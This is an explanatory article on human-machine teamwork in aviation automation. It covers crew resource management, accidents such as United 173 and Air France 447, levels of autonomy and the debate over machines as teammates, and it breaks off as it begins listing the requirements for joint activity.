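# Human-machine teamwork and mutual understanding in autonomous systems

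## Background: flight crews, cockpit automation and how both are approved

In human-machine teamwork, people and machines depend on each other to reach a common goal. Researchers study it among pilots and flight computers, drivers and driver-assistance systems, ships' officers and navigation software, and doctors and diagnostic programs. Older automation performs a fixed function and stops, or returns the task to a person, when conditions fall outside its range. Newer systems pursue a goal and choose how to reach it. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where airlines have relied on automation for decades and investigators have reconstructed in detail how crews worked together and where they failed to.

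### The two-pilot crew

A captain and a first officer fly a modern airliner, and the captain commands. At any moment, one of them is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring, whatever their rank, and they can swap. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines both roles in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying controls the path of the aircraft. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any departure from the intended path and steps in if necessary. Airlines used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), the FAA preferred the newer name because research on crews, accident data and pilots' own experience all pointed to the importance of monitoring.

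The pilot monitoring also talks to air traffic control and works through checklists, but giving a second opinion may matter more than either task. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) suggest that this is possibly the reason for having two pilots. Most of the time, a standard procedure covers the situation and the pilots agree at once. When something abnormal happens, they may have to confer.

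Cockpit crews once included a navigator and a flight engineer. According to *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, computers removed the need for the navigator and, together with more reliable aircraft, for the flight engineer. Replacing the pilot monitoring would be a different kind of change because that pilot's job includes disagreeing with the pilot flying.

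### Autopilot, autothrottle, flight management system

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold a target, such as a heading or an altitude. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, often to keep a chosen speed. The crew load the route into a flight management system, a computer that works out the path and the speeds along it and can pass them to the autopilot and autothrottle as targets. With all three engaged, an airliner can follow its route for hours while the pilots watch and make occasional changes.

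The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) describes automated systems as tools and treats the pilot flying as in control whether those systems are on or off. Both pilots must know where the aircraft is going and be able to fly it there by hand.

A mode is a setting that determines which target an automated system pursues, and how. For example, an autopilot keeps the aircraft level in altitude-hold mode and maintains a set rate of climb or descent in vertical-speed mode. Pilots select many modes themselves, but some changes happen automatically, as when an autopilot climbing to a selected altitude switches to levelling off as the aircraft gets there. A small display in front of each pilot shows the active modes. Pilots have to read it because they may not be able to tell from the feel of the aircraft that a mode has changed.

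Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that the automation is in one state but it is in another. For example, a driver might think that the cruise control is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead when it is only holding a constant speed. The system works as designed, but the car closes on the traffic. Mode confusion often leads flight crews to mismanage the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height) or stray from the intended path, according to *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck*, guidance from Singapore's aviation authority, CAAS. A US industry and government safety group identified such problems as factors in several major accidents.

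Mode confusion is one way of losing situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988 as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a driver sees a ball roll out between parked cars, realizes that a child is probably near, and expects the child to run into the road. Awareness can fail at any of these steps, so a driver who sees the ball may still not brake if they don't realize a child could follow it.

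### United 173 and crew resource management

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland, Oregon. Its cockpit crew consisted of a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer. When they lowered the landing gear, they heard a thump, felt the aircraft swing to the right and did not see all the lights that confirm the gear is locked. They decided to circle at 5,000 feet while they worked on the problem.

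According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the plane had about 13,334 pounds of fuel at the start of the hold and used about 220 pounds a minute, which gave the crew about an hour. Indicators on the wings showed that the main gear was down and locked, and in that case the flight manual allowed a landing at the captain's discretion. The board believed the flight could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the malfunction. The captain kept circling while the cabin crew prepared the passengers for a possible evacuation.

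At about 17:49 the gauges showed 5,000 pounds of fuel. The captain planned to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds left, although 16 more minutes in the air would use roughly 3,500. The flight engineer warned that another fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here", but the captain kept to the plan. The first engine failed shortly before 18:07, and the first officer told the captain that the cause was fuel. The other engines then failed too, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

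The fuel gauges worked and everyone in the cockpit could read them. The quantity was read aloud several times, but nobody converted pounds of fuel into minutes of flying time. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to the crew's remarks about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not understood how serious the situation was or not made it clear to him. Apparently no one was specifically assigned to watch the fuel. The first officer made several subtle comments but did not state his view directly until after an engine had stopped. The board called this a recurring problem, a breakdown in "cockpit management and teamwork", and asked for a change in training. According to the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*, it wanted captains to learn the merits of participative management and other crew members to have assertiveness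 training.

The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a later review of the United 173 accident, cites Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 as a similar case. In 1972, that flight's crew were busy with a landing-gear light while their aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United adopted the resulting approach, crew resource management (CRM), in 1981. According to the FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (1998), by then every US airline operating under the main airline rules had to train its pilots in CRM.

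CRM treats working together as a skill that pilots can practice and instructors can assess. As Shively and colleagues describe it, crews brief each other before the flight and again when the plan changes, shift tasks when one person is overloaded, and volunteer information. They count a message as delivered only once the other person has given feedback on it. CRM assumes that individuals will make mistakes and gives the crew the job of catching them. One technique, "verbalize, verify, monitor", applies directly to automation. The pilot flying announces the mode change, makes it once the other pilot is paying attention, and then both watch whether the aircraft does what they expected. Under US rules, the captain, as pilot in command, is still directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it, but CRM changes the information the captain receives before deciding.

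CRM's effect on safety is less certain than its standing in the industry suggests. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) cites two large reviews, covering aviation and other fields, in which trainees valued the training and reported better attitudes and behavior. Neither review could determine whether organizations became safer. The paper also reports complaints that the training has become a box-ticking exercise at some airlines. The case for CRM therefore rests largely on accidents like the one at Portland, where the missing behavior is clear, and less on measured results. This limitation matters when CRM is proposed as the model for working with machines.

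### Certified aircraft, licensed people

In its report on United 173, the NTSB found that the crew were properly certificated and qualified, and that the aircraft was certificated and maintained as the FAA required. American officials use the word "certificate" for both, but the two approvals are separate and work differently, so it is clearer to say that regulators certify products and license people.

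To have an aircraft certified, the manufacturer must show by analysis and testing that the design meets the safety rules. Later design changes also need approval. United 173 had new fuel gauges, which had been approved as a design change. Pilots had to multiply the single-tank reading by 100 and the similar-looking total by 1,000. The board thought the captain and flight engineer might have confused the two in the last minutes, but it found no sign that they had done so earlier, when it would have mattered. According to the FAA, the board still recommended that engineers, when approving such changes, consider whether an instrument could confuse a pilot. Product approval therefore takes account of the user, but it applies to the equipment.

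To be licensed, each pilot must study, pass examinations and medical checks, and show an examiner that they can fly. Airline pilots repeat such checks throughout their careers. Examiners cannot test every emergency, so they watch a pilot handle a few and infer that the pilot will cope reasonably with others.

To get cockpit automation approved, designers don't have to show that it can handle every situation, because licensed pilots back it up. Alves and colleagues explain that traditional automation does specific, well-defined tasks and disconnects when it detects conditions beyond its certified capability, such as too many faulty sensors. The pilots then take over.

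A machine that takes over a crew member's work fits neither arrangement. If the only remaining pilot is fighting a cockpit fire, the machine cannot simply disconnect. Alves and colleagues give the example of Air France Flight 447, which lost its airspeed readings in 2009 when ice crystals blocked the sensors. The recommended procedure for pilots was to keep pitch and thrust constant. A machine could offer to do the same, but nobody could certify this as safe, because there is no safe way to fly at that height without airspeed data. Pilots are allowed to try it because a license leaves room for judgment in situations that no one has shown to be safe.

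Giving the machine something like a pilot's license does not obviously solve the problem. An examiner can infer from a few emergencies how a pilot would handle the rest because pilots draw on general intelligence and unspoken knowledge. Alves and colleagues doubted that a machine trained on pilots' behavior would generalize in the same way, noting that systems taught emergency procedures had learned only the ones they had seen. AI systems have become far more general since 2018, when they wrote this. But a regulator would still need reason to believe that good performance in twenty test scenarios predicts good performance in a new one, and for machines that reason cannot be familiarity with human beings.

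### From dividing the work to sharing it

Researchers first asked which jobs should go to people and which to machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each does better. According to the list, people are better at noticing patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, while machines are better at responding fast, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. The designer gives each job to whichever is better at it. The list has lasted because it is simple and often right, but it treats the jobs as separable. On United 173, reading the gauge and judging when to land were different jobs, and the crew failed to connect them.

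Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between human and computer control with a ten-level scale in a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. In between, the computer may offer options, recommend one, act if the human approves, or act unless the human objects in time. At level 8 it does the whole job and reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides that the human should know. Alves and colleagues concentrated on these two levels because they judged the problems there to be harder in many ways than at the extremes.

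In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on industrial process control, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, plus the job of watching the machine. People are bad at watching for long when little happens. Their manual skills fade without practice, which becomes rarer as automation improves, yet they have to take over just when things have gone wrong and the work is unusually hard. Four decades later, the FAA describes much the same situation: airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually during takeoff and landing, and data from operations, accidents and incidents point to fading manual skill as a potential weakness.

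More recent work starts from the idea that the machine should take part in the crew's teamwork. The 2010 accident on Qantas Flight 32 shows why this idea is attractive. An engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart after takeoff from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with the damage, much of that time on a flood of alerts. The alerting system often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. They found a workable plan only when they set the list of alerts aside and asked what still worked. The system could detect faults, but its logic could not weigh them against the rest of the situation.

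Shively and colleagues conclude that automation can and should now be treated as a teammate, and propose extending crew resource management (CRM) to include it. Pilot and machine would each be able to question the other, suggest options and give reasons, under agreements made in advance about who does what. The pilot would lead for the foreseeable future. They leave open how a machine should get the attention of a pilot who has stopped listening.

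## From scripted automation to autonomous agents

Shively and colleagues propose a teammate that would help decide what the aircraft does next, which today's autopilots and flight management systems don't do. These systems are scripted automation. Each performs a fixed function, and stops or hands back control when conditions leave its specified range. An autonomous agent pursues a goal, chooses its own actions and adapts them to circumstances that its designers did not list individually.

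US aviation researchers use the term "increasingly autonomous systems" for machines between scripted automation and full autonomy. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, compares them to driver assistance in cars that cannot yet drive themselves everywhere. His typical example is a long two-pilot flight in which one pilot sleeps while the other flies with help from "the box".

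### How the two kinds of machine differ

Suppose an airliner is approaching an airport with thunderstorms nearby. With scripted automation, the pilots decide when to descend and which way to go around the storms, then enter the headings, altitudes and speeds. With an autonomous agent, they could instead give it the goal of landing with enough fuel in reserve and let it work out the descent and detour.

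A machine copilot would have a wider task than an autothrottle, which only adjusts thrust. Rushby writes that it would have to talk on the radio, interpret weather data, adjust the route, taxi the aircraft, and coordinate an evacuation with the cabin crew.

An engineer can look up what an autopilot in altitude-hold mode will do if the aircraft sinks below its target. An autonomous agent might respond to the same drop in different ways depending on fuel, traffic and its prediction of what will happen next. If it relies on a neural network, even its designers may be unable to work out its behavior from a rule. Alves and colleagues note in their 2018 study for NASA that changing a few pixels can change an image classifier's label from "stop sign" to "birdcage".

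Many agents learn, but engineers may freeze them after training or let them keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only frozen systems in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. A pilot flying with a frozen system would not find that its learned behavior had changed overnight.

Scripted automation can stop when it reaches a situation it can't handle, because someone else is there to take over, but an agent that replaces a crew member may have to keep working in conditions that nobody tested.

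Learning is a poor test of whether a machine is an agent. It matters more whether the machine chooses how to reach a goal. A neural network that spots runways is agent-like in that it has learned from data, but it does one narrow job and makes no plans. A planning program that has learned nothing can still choose its own steps by searching through a model of the flight.

### Why a single scale misleads

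Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, like the levels that carmakers use, puts every machine on one line between full human control and full computer control. But a machine can do a great deal of one kind of work and none of another, as Raja Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out in a 2000 paper that EASA uses in its own scheme. They separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, detects another aircraft, assesses the risk of collision, and tells the crew to climb or descend, but on most aircraft the pilots fly the maneuver. Averaging the four functions into one level would hide this division of work, which is what the crew most need to know.

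Intermediate levels of autonomy can be harder for the people involved than higher ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts software agents by the role left to the user. The user and the agent communicate most at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator and both can plan, delegate and carry out tasks. Alves and colleagues report that some researchers consider the human side of intermediate autonomy in road traffic intractable. A designer who assumes that each higher level is an improvement could therefore move a system from an easy arrangement to the hardest one.

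The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2012 that studies of autonomy levels did little to help designers. It objected that these studies focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator.

Newer schemes try to keep the levels but define them better. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes who carries out a task, who breaks it into parts, who starts it and who may change how the parties work together. These distinctions are more useful than asking how autonomous the machine is, but the paper still combines them into five levels aligned with Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Levels probably survive because they are convenient for regulators and others who set requirements.

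### The European levels

Manufacturers use EASA's levels to determine which of the agency's objectives apply to a system that contains machine learning. The levels are guidance. The public comment period on a related rule proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA uses "authority" to mean that one team member can decide something without first getting the other's consent.

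| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Acquires and analyzes information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Not specified |
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps the user acquire or analyze information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically, with decisions under the user's direction | Full |
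| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while the user can override it when safety requires | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

The 2024 table begins at Level 1A. Level 0 comes from a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

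The split within Level 2 matters most for teamwork. EASA says that in cooperation (2A), the system "works to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal". In collaboration (2B), the user and the system "work together and jointly to achieve a predefined shared goal". Only collaboration requires them to share an awareness of the situation. EASA adds that, strictly speaking, a machine has only a representation of the situation, and that the agency uses "awareness" for ease of reading.

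The two arrangements also divide work differently. In both, the designers fix the full set of tasks the system may perform. In cooperation, they also decide in advance who does what and when, whereas in collaboration the pilot and the system can reassign tasks as they go. In one of EASA's examples of collaboration, the shared goal is to manage the flight profile. During the descent, the system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Either could take over a task later, but they must never both hold the same task at once.

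The line between scripted automation and agents is closest to the line between 2A and 2B, but the match is not exact because a 2A system may choose some actions itself. An ordinary autopilot falls outside the 2024 scheme, however much it does automatically, because it contains no machine learning.

EASA gives each product one permanent level based on the most it can do, and tells manufacturers to assume the higher level if in doubt. That makes sense for deciding how much evidence to demand, but a pilot can't learn much from the level about what the system is doing at a given moment, because a 2B system may spend most of a flight doing what a 2A system would do. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed update that extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be somewhere else or absent.

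### What changes for the pilot

A pilot who knows an autopilot's active mode can predict what it will do. In vertical-speed mode with a target descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, the aircraft will descend at that rate until another setting or limit takes effect. A mode display would not explain why an autonomous agent has slowed the aircraft 50 miles early. The agent may have predicted a delay at the airport or turbulence ahead. To predict its next action, the pilot has to know its goal and how it has assessed the situation.

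Pilots need this information before they have to act on it. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State, gave the example of one pilot telling the other that they will reduce speed if they hit turbulence. The other pilot then knows what will happen, what will trigger it and why, and can object while there is still time. Pritchett wants machines to explain their plans in the same way.

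The pilot also has to communicate with the machine. A pilot only has to give an autopilot its targets, but would have to tell an agent planning a route that a passenger has fallen ill, or that the captain does not trust the forecast. EASA treats communication as essential to collaboration but not to cooperation.

A machine that plans can also start tasks on its own. Autopilots already change some modes automatically, but these changes follow from targets the pilots have set. An agent might begin to configure the aircraft for landing because it judges that it is time to do so. Alves and colleagues propose that the agent explain any action the pilot did not command. This protects the pilot from surprises, but explanations take attention, and a long one can distract the pilot during a busy approach.

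Once the pilot and the agent each have a plan, they can disagree. An autopilot can follow a bad instruction, but it does not assess whether the crew should land. An agent might decide to continue an automatic landing when the pilot wants to abandon it. At Level 2, the pilot can override the agent, even if the agent is right. Pilots have held on to mistaken views despite clear evidence and warnings from colleagues, so Alves et al. want the machine to be able to argue its case. Rushby adds that the human is sometimes right, as on Qantas Flight 32, so the machine must also be able to take advice.

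Finally, designers can no longer assume that a human will be free to take back control. Human pilots transfer control with set phrases, such as "your airplane" and "my airplane", so that both know who is flying. Rushby writes that current automation "dumps a difficult situation in the pilot's lap, without warning". Pritchett similarly criticizes most autonomous systems for being unable to recognize that they are reaching their limits and ask for help. An agent should at least be able to do that, but if one pilot is asleep and the other is dealing with a cockpit fire, nobody may be free to respond.

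### Three problems and three ways to build the machine

Alves and colleagues at Honeywell and the research institute SRI examined what would happen if such a machine took over part of a two-pilot crew's work. One problem they identified was integration. Each automated system today mostly stays within its own subsystem, and the pilots coordinate these systems to fly the aircraft. A machine that takes over some of this work has to account for how the aircraft's systems affect one another and determine which procedures apply and which of them matters now.

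Another problem is that a machine in the crew would have to take part in crew resource management (CRM). Some of this is easy to specify, such as the requirement that at every moment either the pilot or the machine must have accepted responsibility for flying. A productive discussion between them is much harder to specify, so the team expected that only simulation, experiment and experience could show whether it worked.

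They called the remaining problem "never give up", because a machine has to keep operating after a fault if no pilot is free to take over. Engineers often calculate the risk of a critical failure over a short period, such as the few minutes around landing. A machine crew member would have to work for the whole flight, so faults would have far more time to occur.

The study describes three ways to build such a machine:

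- **Explicit requirements.** Engineers write down what the machine should do in each phase and procedure of a flight, then program it much as they program conventional avionics. Others can inspect the result, but it may fail in a situation that nobody thought of.
- **Machine learning.** Engineers train the machine on the behavior of human pilots. This can capture skills that pilots cannot put into words, but the result may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.
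- **Model-based synthesis.** Engineers build a model of a complete flight, and the machine works out its actions during the flight by searching that model for a plan. It can produce plans that nobody wrote in advance. A search may take too long, however, and its answer is only as good as the model.

The third approach comes closest to the definition of an agent while still giving engineers a model they can check. If a search succeeds, its correctness depends on whether the model is valid and complete, which the team considered feasible to determine. Learned systems have become more flexible since 2018 but are still hard to inspect. EASA reported in 2024 that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based methods, in which the program reasons from explicit facts and rules, because of aviation's safety standards. Designers can also combine the approaches, such as by using a learned system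 to understand speech and a conventional one to fly.

### Air France 447, with and without an agent

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard, at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became unreliable.

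The automation worked as designed. The autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust. The flight controls switched to a backup mode that lacked the normal protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Two pilots who had been supervising a routine cruise now had to fly by hand at night and work out what had failed.

The pilot flying raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, then fell for about three and a half minutes into the ocean, killing everyone aboard. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute of failing, but by then the aircraft was close to a stall or already in one.

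The stall warning followed a script too. It treated its measurements as invalid at very low speeds and stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. The designers had not planned for an aircraft flying so slowly.

An agent that stayed engaged could have told the crew that the airspeed readings disagreed, then offered to hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust constant, as the procedure for pilots recommends, while they looked for the cause. Rushby words the offer as "I'll hold it straight and level while you trouble shoot". The pilots would have known who was flying and had time to think.

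Alves and colleagues suggest that a machine might do slightly better than the procedure by combining the last good air data with live groundspeed, which does not depend on the pitot tubes. If the aircraft keeps its heading and the wind stays the same, a change in groundspeed implies an equal change in speed through the air along that heading:

estimated airspeed = last good airspeed + change in groundspeed

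For example, if the last good airspeed value was 470 knots and groundspeed has since fallen by 15 knots, the aircraft is probably moving through the air at about 455 knots. (This true airspeed is higher at altitude than the speed shown on the pilots' main displays.) But if groundspeed fell because the headwind grew by 15 knots, the airspeed is still 470 knots and the estimate is wrong.

Such an error could be dangerous at that height. An aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly. If it flies too fast, it encounters Mach buffet, a shaking that begins as air flowing over the wings approaches the speed of sound. At high cruising altitudes, the range between these speeds is narrow, and without airspeed data the machine could leave it without detecting the change. Better software cannot supply the missing measurement, so nobody could certify the offer as safe.

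The offer would probably have been enough, because the readings came back so soon, though the agent could not have known they would. Two qualified people in the cockpit could also take control, so the accident is a stronger argument for handing over well than for never handing over. The case for "never give up" is stronger when the only pilot is busy.

In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all its hydraulic systems, and its crew steered toward Sioux City by varying engine thrust. Alves and colleagues think an adaptive controller could do this too, but nobody could certify it as safe. They propose looser certification requirements for such emergencies. Air traffic controllers would treat the flight as if a pilot had declared an emergency, and the machine would drop its original goal and try to land as soon as possible.

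This proposal would create two new risks. A manufacturer might label a difficult case an emergency to escape the strict rules, or the machine might enter its emergency behavior when nothing serious was wrong. Rushby says "never give up" must not become a "getout" or a trap. The team proposes an independent monitor to guard against unnecessary emergency behavior. Preventing manufacturers from misusing the emergency label would require regulators to say in advance which situations qualify, which is hard for emergencies nobody has foreseen.

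### Is anything fully autonomous?

Pritchett objects to the word "autonomy" because it implies independence. "Is anything fully autonomous? Should it be?" she asked in her 2026 talk, as Aerospace America reports. Nobody clears an aircraft for takeoff without limits on what it may do. Scripted automation and agents may differ only in degree, since an autopilot holding an altitude already pursues a goal of a kind and corrects for gusts that nobody specified individually.

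Scripted automation and autonomous agents differ in degree, and Alves and colleagues agree that autonomy is "not a binary property". But an agent does not have to be independent. A first officer follows the captain, the airline's procedures and the controller's instructions, and still works out how to do much of the job. An autopilot applies the same control rules to every gust and does not assess whether the altitude is worth holding, whereas an agent could conclude that the aircraft should be somewhere else.

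A gradual change in the machine can also have an abrupt consequence for the crew, because a pilot either is or isn't ready to take over when the machine stops, and a safety case that relies on a takeover requires one who is. It is therefore more useful to classify each function in a particular situation than to label a whole product. The same system might follow a script when it holds a heading and act as an agent when it chooses where to divert.

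Pritchett's objection supports this way of thinking. She wants engineers to design the human and machine roles together, not to stop building capable machines. She considers this joint design harder than designing an independent system.

### Systems in 2025 and 2026

Airliners still rely on scripted autopilots, autothrottles and flight management systems. Garmin's Autoland, first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, is harder to classify. If the pilot cannot fly, it selects an airport, flies there and lands. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. It chooses a destination and lands without returning control to a person, as an agent might. But it follows fixed criteria for one narrow purpose, so it is best described as scripted automation with an unusually wide task.

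Many of the machine-learning systems closest to use in aviation are narrow. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerting as the likely first application in Europe, followed by traffic detection. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation, lists use cases that include computer vision for spotting other aircraft, debris on runways and obstacles on drone delivery pads. Most of these systems help people decide what to do. An experimental taxiing system from Boeing and EASA goes further by moving the aircraft itself. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the crew monitor it and can override or disconnect it at any time, so it still depends on people who are ready to take over.

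Merlin Pilot, from the US company Merlin Labs, is closer to an agent. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes a flight-control computer linked to a system that interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control and generates replies. Merlin Pilot can turn an instruction about heading, altitude or airspeed into a command for the aircraft. The company is aiming for autonomous operation from takeoff to touchdown, a much wider task than an autopilot's. However, obeying a controller's instruction requires less judgment than deciding what to do when no instruction fits. In August 2026, Merlin announced that New Zealand's regulator had reviewed how the company tested and verified the software for both components. The system does not yet have final certification.

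## What makes a human and a machine a team

Merlin Pilot can obey a controller's spoken instruction, as can a new first officer. But a captain expects more from a first officer, such as noticing when an instruction makes no sense and saying so without being asked. Research on human-machine teams is largely about how to get this kind of contribution from a machine and whether people can use it.

### Goal, roles and interdependence

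A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one machine agent working toward a common goal. Each has a role in reaching it and depends on the other's work. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper on electric air taxis by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, uses much the same definition. It adds that the machine needs some freedom to act and decide within its role.

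To be a team, a human and a machine must adjust to each other as well as have a common goal and separate roles. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, give the example of two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms. They are not playing a duet, because neither adjusts to the other. If a drone inspects an airliner's left wing while a mechanic inspects the right, they are only working side by side. They start to work as a team if a crack found by one changes where the other looks.

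When a person uses a tool, only the person adjusts. A pilot relies on the autothrottle to hold a speed, but the autothrottle does not help decide whether that speed suits the approach, and it cannot compensate if the pilot chooses badly.

Teams are one kind of what Klein and colleagues call joint activity, which requires only that the parties intend to work together and that their work is interdependent. Drivers on a highway, for example, coordinate with strangers although they share no goal beyond getting home safely. A driverless car merging into traffic therefore has to coordinate with the drivers around it, even though they are not a team.

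In the robotics paper *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe someone or something as dependent when it lacks a capacity it needs to do an activity competently. The capacity may be knowledge, a skill or a resource such as time. They define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage these dependencies.

Some dependencies are "hard", meaning that the work cannot go ahead without help. A robot that cannot open doors needs someone to open them. Others are "soft", meaning that each party could manage alone but would do better with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies. This is a judgment from experience, but United 173 fits it well. The captain could read the fuel gauge himself, but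 he would have done much better with a plain warning of how few minutes of fuel were left.

Help also creates new work. A guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person has to direct the dog. Similarly, a pilot who gets advice from a machine has to check the advice and tell the machine what it cannot detect.

Soft dependencies are easy to lose when designers divide tasks according to who does each one better. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. The pilots had to improvise, using whatever they knew about the state of the aircraft. If a machine takes over a routine task, the pilot may lose the knowledge that came from doing it.

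### Teammate or tool?

Shively and colleagues argue for automated teammates by pointing to what machines can now do, such as suggesting courses of action and monitoring what the pilot does. The pilot and the machine also have different information, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes if they keep each other informed. Crew resource management (CRM) already teaches people to do this, and designers can build on it.

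The weakest part of this argument is the step from human crews to human-machine crews. Neogi and her co-authors, who support research on teaming, accept that findings about human teams will not apply exactly to teams that include machines. The evidence that CRM makes even all-human crews safer is also limited.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the comparison with human teams in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*. He starts with experiments at Stanford in which Clifford Nass showed that people respond socially to computers designed to resemble people. Shneiderman thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that designers should make computers human-like, because other designs might work better. Nass later wrote with Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates", because people react badly when a machine falls short of the human role they expect it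 to fill.

Shneiderman prefers "supertools" and "tele-bots", devices that people control even when they are highly automated. One of his reasons is that computers are never legally or morally responsible for what happens. Hardly anyone who wants machines as teammates denies this. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), want machines to be "team players" and also hold that only people are responsible for consequences. But responsibility does not determine how closely two parties must work together. For example, a guide dog and its owner depend on each other at every street corner, even though nobody holds the dog legally responsible.

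His point about distinctive capabilities is stronger. Computers have huge databases, unusual sensors and rich displays, and designers who imitate people may waste these capabilities. For example, one team had a rescue robot describe its video to the operators in text messages, although the video would have given them more information, faster. This is a good argument against copying human conversation, but a machine can share work closely with a pilot without resembling one, and a map with adjustable settings may do this better than a voice.

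Shneiderman also reserves creativity for people. That premise has held up poorly since 2021, because AI systems now produce original work, and it matters little for most cockpit tasks.

Both sides use NASA's Mars rovers as an example. Shneiderman sees the rovers as a success of human control combined with automation, not as teammates. Bradshaw and colleagues see the early rovers as a case of under-reliance on a capable machine, because NASA did not fully trust the rovers to act by themselves and a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Calling a rover a teammate or a tool does not settle the more important disagreement about how much it should do before requesting human input.

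Labels can still do harm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which companies and governments use to suggest that an AI decision system is safe. In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. Wilson and his co-authors argue that most decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase hides what the person can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in changes anything. There is also a legal incentive to use the phrase. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person with little influence can remove those rights.

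The paper warns in passing that the word "collaboration" can make machines seem human, though it is not mainly about teams. The word "team" could serve the same purpose if a company used it for a pilot who watches a screen and has no time to intervene. The questions Wilson and colleagues would ask about a loop apply equally well to a supposed team.

Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Whether a machine counts as a "teammate" depends on how much people take the word to imply, and Shneiderman himself does not mind if users say it. The design choices are harder. Engineers have to decide whether the machine gives information only when asked or also unprompted, whether it may object to the pilot's plan, and whether it shows data or recommends an action. Experiments can help with these decisions.

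### What joint activity requires

People who work together often coordinate without noticing it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) draws on the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation to set out four requirements for teamwork.

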